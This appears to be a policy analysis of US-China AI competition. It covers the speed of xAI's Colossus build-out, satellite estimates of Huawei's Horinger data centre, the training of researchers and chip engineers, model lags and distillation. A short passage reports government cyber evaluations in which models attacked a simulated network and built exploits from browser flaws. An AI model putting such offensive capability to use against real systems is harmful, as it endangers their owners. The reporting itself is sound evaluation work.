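In 2024 xAI wanted to run 100,000 Nvidia H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. Utilities told the company that supplying the power would take years. xAI says in *Our gigafactory* that it was told the project would take 24 months and that it finished in four. It then doubled the number of processors in 92 days.

xAI saved much of the time needed to build Colossus 1 by reusing a former Electrolux appliance factory. It brought in mobile gas turbines for electricity and switched on the first processors about four months later, in September 2024. The grid connection followed, and by May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 megawatts. Satellite images suggest that this has since risen to 300. xAI has removed most of the turbines, so at this site they were a temporary supply.

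The company used the same method on a much larger scale for Colossus 2. It bought a nearly new building of about a million square feet in Memphis, a warehouse across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the site of an old power plant nearby that still had its high-voltage lines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that crews began clearing land beside the Memphis building at the end of February 2025 and had installed 121 chillers by early September. In October the first 110,000 processors were running on 239 megawatts. By June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts and computing power equal to that of 1.1 million H100s.

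These speeds mostly show how fast a company can install power, cooling and processors around existing buildings. To copy the method, a state needs empty warehouses near a gas supply, a large stock of processors, and turbines, which may be the hardest to find. In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power and ran on about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. xAI accounts for two thirds of the order book of Solaris, which rents it most of those turbines, and SpaceX agreed in April to buy another $2 billion worth. A few companies can jump the queue this way, but there are not enough turbines for everyone to do so.

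### Permits and pollution at Colossus

xAI also saved time on permits, and this part of the method may still fail. At Colossus 1 it had a permit for 15 turbines, while aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. In Mississippi the state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that its turbines needed no permit, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year.

The civil rights organisation NAACP, which sued xAI in April 2026, alleges that the company had installed at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP puts their potential emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, at some 1,700 tons a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons. The increase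 is plausible, because at the same rate of emissions the 1.3 gigawatts in place by May would produce about 4,500 tons.

Moon (2026) reported in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* that the US Justice Department took xAI's side. In October the court refused the department's request to end the case. On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI its view but found that the court did not have to follow that view, and the case continues.

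Fines alone would probably not deter a company in xAI's position. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation and imposed the maximum for a year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay slightly more than that every month to use Colossus 1 and 2. An order to switch the turbines off would be far more serious, because xAI has said its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The state approved 41 permanent generators in March 2026, but environmental lawyers appealed, and by May xAI had not installed any.

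The xAI case suggests that relying on a regulator's informal assurance is risky for a government that wants to build quickly. xAI had federal support but was still sued under a law that Congress had not changed. A state with weaker courts would face less of this risk, but people living near the turbines would be exposed to the same pollution.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. The dates and projections below are from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and its page on Colossus 2. IT power is the electricity used by the servers and network, excluding cooling and other overheads.

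| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| First processors running | October 2025 | June 2025 |
| IT power in summer 2026 | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Computing power in summer 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | About 1,180 | About 480 |
| Projection | 1,824,000 H100e on 1,531 MW in early 2027 | 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028 |

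Neither company publishes all of these figures. Epoch AI gets many of them from satellite images, mainly by looking at the cooling equipment, since a data centre has to remove about as much heat as it uses electricity. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the formula

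IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / overhead

where the overhead covers heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, the images show seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building implies almost exactly the same.

The next step is to divide the IT power by the power each processor needs, including its share of the server and network. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of processor at Horinger from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after Huawei sells them. They concluded that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

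Analysts also have to work out whether a finished building is in use. One sign is water vapour above a cooling tower. Another is a coloured ghost image around a fan, which appears because the blades move slightly between the moments when the satellite records each colour.

The method can produce large errors if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects four out of five estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

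The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is 13 percent of the central estimate for Colossus 2, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Colossus 2 has much more computing capacity.

Epoch AI may have missed a larger Chinese site, which is a more serious possibility because its database covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called it the world's largest single AI computing facility. Its planned capacity is 2 gigawatts, but that figure does not show how many processors have been installed.

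Official totals also make a very large hidden cluster in the region unlikely. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts the computing capacity of all Inner Mongolia at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier. That equals roughly 180,000 H100e if the figure counts 8-bit arithmetic, or 370,000 if it counts 16-bit. Colossus 2 alone has three to six times that capacity.

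### Does China's electricity make up for its shortage of chips?

Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice as much as the United States. China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most of these plants run less than half the time. A new data centre can therefore draw on existing plants, whereas a typical American power plant that joins the queue for a grid connection now will not be connected until about 2031.

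Chinese processors reduce this advantage because they use more energy. Huawei's large system of linked 910Cs needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing power. The satellite estimates show a similar gap, with Colossus 2 having about 2.5 times as many H100e per megawatt as Horinger. After adjusting for this difference, China's spare electricity would support as much computing as 110 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. Goujon and colleagues think this would still be enough to match American computing power in 2030, if China had the processors.

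Electricity is scarce for American AI companies but not for Chinese ones, because China has far fewer chips to power. Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100e of processors in 2026. At Horinger's power use per H100e, running them all would take about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, or a little over 3 gigawatts with cooling. China adds more than 30 times that much coal capacity every year. Nvidia's 2026 output needs roughly 20 gigawatts of IT power even at Colossus 2's lower power use per H100e, and most of those chips go to the United States.

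Cheap power makes inefficient processors more tolerable. An extrapolation from the Carnegie figures puts the cost of multiplying a 100-megawatt American site's electricity bill by 2.5 at about $660 million over the site's lifetime. The extra buildings and cooling would cost more, at $1.8 billion for another 150 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's construction estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt. China can probably build for less, and a government that cares about security could accept either cost. This spending would let China run the chips it has, but it would not increase its supply of them.

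The efficiency gap may also persist. Horinger's next large building will use the newer Ascend 950 chip and should add 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts, fewer per megawatt than the site has now.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese data centres are short of processors, but it is not conclusive. About 24 percent of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly empty, and Epoch AI reduces its estimates for Huawei's buildings accordingly. Huawei's second building lacked only a few cooling towers in February 2025 but did not start running until May 2026. The first had taken less than four months from that stage. Huawei may have had too few processors to fill the second building, or it may have been slow to finish the cooling.

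Chinese construction was not obviously faster either. The Horinger site took 20 months to reach first operation, which is between the Carnegie estimates for American sites with and without their own generators. One site can't establish how fast China builds, particularly if its owner had little reason to hurry.

For now, the supply of processors determines how soon Chinese clusters can open, so building power plants faster would not open them any sooner. If China solves its memory and chipmaking problems in the 2030s, it could start using the new processors almost at once. The United States has the opposite problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if companies commit to chip deliveries years ahead and the power is late, processors could sit in warehouses.

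## How long does it take to train or recruit AI researchers and chip engineers?

A student entering university at 18 can do useful AI research six or seven years later. Training an engineer who can lead the development of a new chip process takes more than fifteen years, most of them spent in working factories. A state can also hire experienced people from abroad in months, if they are willing to come.

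China has plenty of AI researchers because it began training them long before 2019. It has far fewer engineers who have worked in the most advanced chip factories, and it can't easily train more without EUV machines.

### Why process engineers take longer

A first degree normally takes four years and a doctorate another four to six, but AI researchers often do publishable work well before they finish. Many of their experiments give results within hours or days, so a student can make and correct many mistakes in a year. In one fast case, Yang Zhilin finished his first degree in 2015, was lead author of widely cited papers during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and founded the Chinese AI company Moonshot in 2023 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*).

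Process engineers develop and adjust the steps that turn a wafer into chips, and equipment engineers keep the machines running. Their experiments are much slower than AI researchers', since a leading-edge wafer spends three to five months in the fab. Much of their skill is also tacit. TSMC allows five to seven years to develop a new process node and build the fab to run it, so an engineer who starts at 24 is about 30 after following only one node from development to full output.

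| | AI researcher | Process engineer |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | 4 years | 4 years |
| Graduate study | 4–6 years, often productive after 2–3 | About 2 years |
| Learning on the job | Months | 1–2 years for one part of the process, 10 or more to lead a new node |
| Total | 6–10 years | 7–8 years for routine work, 16 or more to lead |

The figures for learning on the job are rough estimates, but TSMC's experience abroad suggests they are realistic. In 1996, TSMC decided to build its first American fab, WaferTech. The fab took four years to run normally, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later blamed "people problems" as well as costs. For its Arizona site, TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired engineers to Taiwan to train for a year or more.

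TSMC has set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 universities in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues, and close to 90 percent of its 83,000 employees are Taiwanese. Even so, Patel and colleagues think a fab in the United Arab Emirates, which TSMC reportedly discussed in 2025, could have delayed the one in Arizona, because only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers can start up a foreign fab.

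### Where leading AI researchers study and work

The best data on AI researchers come from studies of people who publish at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. They counted researchers with a first degree from China as Chinese in origin. Earlier studies did the same with much smaller samples, including 675 authors in 2019.

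| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors who are in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors with a first degree from China rose, and so did the proportion of them who stayed. Multiplying the two gives the share of all authors who earned a first degree in China and stayed, which was 26 percent in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. If the proportion who stayed had not changed, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent, so the two increases contributed about equally.

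The same calculation suggests that only about 2 of the 41 percentage points are people who took their first degree elsewhere. China trains its own researchers and attracts very few others. For every 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, there was one American-origin researcher in China. Among all researchers in the sample who work outside the country of their first degree, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 and China a net loss of 1,729. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the previous two years.

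Conference papers probably understate American strength, because the leading American AI companies now keep much of their best work secret. Google ranked first among employers in 2022 but was behind Peking University in 2025. The change may partly reflect how much each lets its staff publish.

China also trains more scientists and engineers in general. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites projections of 77,000 Chinese doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. That is about 55 per million people in China and 115 per million in the United States. The totals matter more in a contest between states, but they are a poor measure of quality, and many of the American doctorates go to foreign students.

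### Who trained DeepSeek's researchers?

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led people to ask where its staff had trained. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers, using the institutions listed for each in OpenAlex, a public database of research. Their June 2026 update, published through the Hoover Institution, covers seven papers.

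| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 |

In the original study, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent just one year in the United States. Most of DeepSeek's authors therefore learned AI research in China, and a ban on Chinese students at American universities would have affected only a minority of them.

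The core of the company looks more international, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had purely Chinese careers in the 2026 data. But some of the foreign careers are probably errors, because OpenAlex can easily mix up people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved repeatedly between the two countries, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his business in China. Other authors appear in the data as employees of Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company. Such errors make foreign experience look more common than it is, so the true share of authors trained wholly in China may be well above 54 percent.

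They also weaken Zegart and Johnston's argument that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press believed. The argument relies on citation counts from the same database, in which the average author had published 61 works. Liang has said that his team was mostly new graduates from top universities, doctoral students on internships, and people a few years out of university. His description fits the short training path for AI researchers.

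Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. In their update, 70.3 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. But everyone in the sample had written a paper for a Chinese company, so people who studied in the United States and stayed there were unlikely to be included.

Sheehan and Zhuang ran a better test by following the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. By this measure, a Chinese researcher who reaches the United States is far more likely to add to American capability than to China's.

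### Hiring people who already have the experience

The ten who returned to China were influential despite their small number. Two founded companies, including Yang, two took senior positions at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are going back. One person who has already trained a large model can save a new team months of failed experiments.

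Experienced recruits can save chipmakers years. Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before he became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. SMIC was struggling with its 28 nm process when he arrived, but it reached 14 nm in two years and 7 nm in four. In a December 2020 letter offering to resign, Liang wrote that his team had done in three years what would normally take ten or more. He was defending his own record, but SMIC did progress unusually fast after he joined. He also wrote that the team had more than 2,000 engineers, so SMIC already had a large workforce for him to direct.

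Hiring veterans is not enough without that kind of organisation. Wuhan Hongxin, a Chinese start-up, hired TSMC's former head of research, Chiang Shang-yi, as its chief executive. It also hired more than 50 other people from TSMC, according to Nikkei Asia. The company ran out of money in 2020 without making a chip.

China's EUV programme recruited people from ASML. Reuters reported that it looked for retired engineers of Chinese origin, who had the knowledge but fewer ties to their old employer, and that China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The project also has around 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble lithography machines. This is a sensible way to pass on tacit knowledge, because the graduates can learn from the veterans on the job.

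The recruits probably help explain why China had a prototype after about four years of serious work, while ASML needed nine. They were less help with the optics. Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, so ASML's engineers know how the mirrors must perform but may not know how to polish them.

### Trying to stop people from moving

In October 2022 the United States began requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. The rule forced many senior people at Chinese chip companies to choose between their job and their US citizenship or green card. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American executives at 16 listed Chinese companies. One was Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC. The company's annual report later listed him as a Chinese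 citizen again.

The rule affected the service engineers of American toolmakers first. It does much less to stop recruitment from Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, because most engineers there are not US persons. In 2023 the United States exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms.

**Prosecutions in Taiwan.** In 2022 Taiwan made passing its most important technologies to China a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. In March 2025 its investigators accused SMIC of using a Samoa-registered company as a front to recruit engineers in Taiwan, and said they had looked into more than 100 cases of illegal recruitment since 2020. Taiwan also prosecutes cases involving friendlier countries. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process, allegedly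 to help a Japanese toolmaker, and sought up to 14 years in prison.

Such cases can discourage theft, but they do little to stop engineers from taking their skills to another employer. An engineer who moves to Shanghai openly and takes no documents has generally broken no law. Courts are also slow. TSMC sued Liang Mong-song in 2011 over his move to Samsung and won in 2015, when Samsung was already mass-producing the 14 nm chips he had worked on.

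**Chinese travel limits.** China also tries to keep its experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to encourage them to stay, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). Travel limits may keep people from leaving, but they may also discourage researchers in places like California from returning to China, since it could be hard to leave again.

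**American visas.** Since 2020 the United States has barred some Chinese graduate students in technical subjects. Stan reports that the government has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the latest year. This implies that the number was still more than half its 2017 level a year earlier.

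Broad visa limits look counterproductive as a way of slowing China's build-up. If almost nine out of ten researchers stay in America, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, keeping 100 out denies China about ten experienced returnees and leaves it with around 90 people it would otherwise have lost. They may learn less in China than they would have in America, though that difference is shrinking. The case for restrictions is that some students will take what they learn back to China or steal secrets. Screening people who would work on the most sensitive projects is easier to defend than broad limits.

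### Is talent the slowest input?

Training an AI researcher from the age of 18 takes longer than building a chip factory and several times as long as building a data centre. This could make people the slowest input for a state that, unlike China, started from nothing.

China began expanding its universities in 1999, and annual admissions rose from about one million to six million within a decade. In 2012 the government made AI a "special discipline", and dozens of universities set up degrees in it, according to MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that has since closed. A student who started a degree that year could have finished a doctorate in about 2021, shortly before ChatGPT set off the AI boom. MacroPolo counted about 100 Chinese AI scientists at NeurIPS in 2009 and roughly ten times as many a decade later.

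More AI researchers are in training in China. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times article, reported that China had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018. Students from the earliest of these programmes who go on to doctorates will mostly finish them around 2028. As with Japan's preparations for a nuclear weapon, China had completed a slow step before it needed the result, though it did not plan all of this as a response to American power.

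Europe keeps only 60 percent of the leading AI researchers it educates, compared with 89 percent for the United States and 77 percent for South Korea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A European government that wanted its own leading AI company could recruit back some of those who left, but training new students would take until the mid-2030s.

China's supply of chip engineers is harder to judge, because skill and equipment depend on each other. SMIC's engineers have become very good at multipatterning because they do it every day. But they can't learn to run an EUV production line until China has a working EUV machine, and the machine's builders need experienced users to tell them what is wrong with it. Export controls on machines therefore also delay training for the engineers who would use them. Doubling the number of engineering graduates would not shorten this delay by much.

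### Can AI systems do the researchers' work?

The time it takes to train a researcher matters less if software can do the job. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on part of that job, which they call experimental research taste. They gave the models eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI companies. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

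Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing power each model's experiments needed to reach a given score. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. By this measure, a model that reaches the experts' score with half the computing power has twice the taste. Only about three experts worked on each problem, so the standard is not the best that any human could do. The problems were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure skill at choosing what to work on. But it does measure skill at designing experiments, which is a large part of what a state hopes to get from years of doctoral training.

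AI also helps the researchers a state already has. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which the evaluation group METR randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models and eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task. It also compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

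If AI systems can do this work as well as good researchers, computing power becomes the main limit again. Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on experimental computing power, so in simplified form

research progress = computing power for experiments × taste

Suppose a leader has ten times as much computing power as its rival, but the rival's researchers choose experiments twice as well. The leader then makes progress five times as fast as the rival. If both replace their researchers with equally good AI systems, the rival no longer chooses better experiments, and the leader progresses ten times as fast. Unlike human researchers, the AI systems also need processors to run on.

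This is bad for China, which has more leading researchers than the United States but much less computing power. States with money and processors but few experts, such as the United Arab Emirates, gain the most. China would lose even more ground if its AI systems were worse, because a system with half the taste of the best one would need twice as much computing power for the same result.

Chip engineers will probably be harder than AI researchers to replace with AI systems. An AI system might need fewer fab experiments by choosing better ones, but each wafer would still take months to process. TSMC's engineers also never wrote down much of what they know, so an AI system can't learn it by reading.

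## Can a state keep up in AI while its hardware lags?

China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 72 percent, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. According to Goujon and colleagues, American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The performance gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over the same period.

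Chinese developers have kept up in AI despite lagging hardware by finding more efficient methods, training on the outputs of American models, linking thousands of weaker processors, and renting computing power abroad. These measures are enough to build a few very good models, but they help much less with running them for hundreds of millions of people, because every answer takes processor time.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

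CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. It treats models like students and test tasks like exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models had the same ability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only two months. CAISI works for China's rival, but it chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for them.

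Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index and calculates for each day how long ago the best American model had the best Chinese model's current score. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a similar analysis of cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested two Chinese open-weight models.

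| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI, cyber skills of open-weight models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 percent, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Such figures depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics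 competition, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 percent on a private programming test, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, made the gap look even smaller. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of web-design coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had concluded that China had caught up.

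Government testers were less impressed by Kimi K3. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. Given 41 known flaws in a web browser, the best American models turned about 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 turned none. Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so K3 probably kept pace with American progress without gaining on it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

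In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated China and a group of rich democracies led by the United States "at parity" in AI models, but rated the democracies "dominant" in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. They gave the parity rating even though they put Chinese models three to fourteen months behind and say that American developers made every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023. The rating also considers adoption, where China does better. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American ones for 31 percent.

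A large hardware gap can produce a short lag because the whole field moves so fast. Suppose the leader trains its best model with *R* times as much effective computing power as the follower, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor *g* a year, the follower's lag in years is

*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*

As a hypothetical example, if each year the computing power for the largest models quadruples and better methods triple what each unit achieves, *g* is 12. A tenfold disadvantage then means a lag of 11 months. If the follower concentrates its processors on one model and cuts the disadvantage to fivefold, the lag falls to about eight months. The follower still has only a fifth of the leader's computing power, so measuring the gap in months can make a state look much closer to its rival than it is.

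### How DeepSeek saved computing power

The best-known example of Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The usual estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

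*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters every time would have needed 18 times as many. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the record of the conversation that a model keeps in memory.

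Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took six times as much computation as the March 2025 version of V3 and scored 11 points lower on the index. xAI's Grok 3, from early 2025, took about 100 times as much as V3 and scored only two points higher. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. Grok 3 was unusually large for its score, but V3 still used impressively little computation for its own.

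The hardware shortage probably encouraged this kind of work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more cheaply after the export controls of 2022. The shift could have other causes, since developers everywhere want lower costs. DeepSeek also still relied on American hardware for V3, which it trained on Nvidia's H800, a slightly weakened chip that it could buy legally until late 2023.

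Efficiency helps less with the work before the final training run. Developers first have to test designs and data on many smaller models, and the final run may use a fifth or less of the project's total computing power, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in mid-2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese ones used tens of billions. He said Chinese developers were far from being able to train a model that large.

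Efficient methods also help the leader. If a new method doubles what each processor can do and both sides adopt it, *R* does not change. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the United States gains more in absolute terms because it can apply each improvement to far more processors. Chinese companies make their methods easier to adopt by publishing their models, a practice Xi Jinping endorsed in July 2026. American companies keep more of their methods secret, so they can copy Chinese ideas more easily than Chinese companies can copy theirs. The main exception is work that makes up for weaknesses specific to Huawei's chips, which is of little use to a company with Nvidia's.

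### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to answer the same way. This saves much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer paid for.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese models owe to distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, K3's weak cyber results support the accusation. But a developer that tuned its model to popular tests, or lacked the computing power to train it on long tasks, could easily get the same pattern of results.

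Distillation can shorten a lag but is unlikely to remove it. The follower has to wait until the stronger model is available, then collect its answers and train on them, while the leader works on the next model. The leader can also restrict access. American officials have considered requiring AI companies to check who their customers are, and Ahmed reported in November that a crackdown on distillation was adding to Chinese developers' problems.

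The United States restricted access far more drastically in June 2026, though apparently for a different reason. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government's main concern was reportedly the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had said that an early version of Mythos had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Fable later became available to the public again.

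The licence requirement does not stop China from using more efficient methods, linking Huawei's chips or renting Nvidia's. It could slow distillation, but only from those two models, and Chinese developers could still use answers they had already collected or query other American models. K3 came out only about a month later, so its performance is very weak evidence of whether the requirement would work.

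The shutdown also hurt the United States. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, which gave them a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded.

### Renting processors abroad

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia processors in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. The processors never enter China, so the ban on shipping them there does not apply. Renting is also quick, since the data centre is already built and has a power supply.

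By ChinaTalk's rough estimate, Chinese companies rent computing power equivalent to about a million H100 chips, more than they get from any other source and more than Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

Rented processors are good for training because they are the same ones American developers use. But renting is hardly internal balancing, since the tenant builds nothing of its own and depends on its rival's permission. The American rule of November 2026 now covers large rentals to Chinese companies. If the United States enforces it well, Chinese developers will have to move that work to domestic data centres, which Goujon and colleagues say are already struggling to meet demand.

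### Linking thousands of weaker chips

The largest models do not fit on one processor, so developers divide them among many. These processors have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them very closely. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into what is effectively one machine, rated at about 300 H100e. Cunningham considers that about the right size for running DeepSeek's V4, which engineers would otherwise have to spread across dozens of ordinary eight-chip servers.

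The much larger Atlas 950 combines 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic equals that of about 1,800 Nvidia B300s, or 25 of Nvidia's standard racks.

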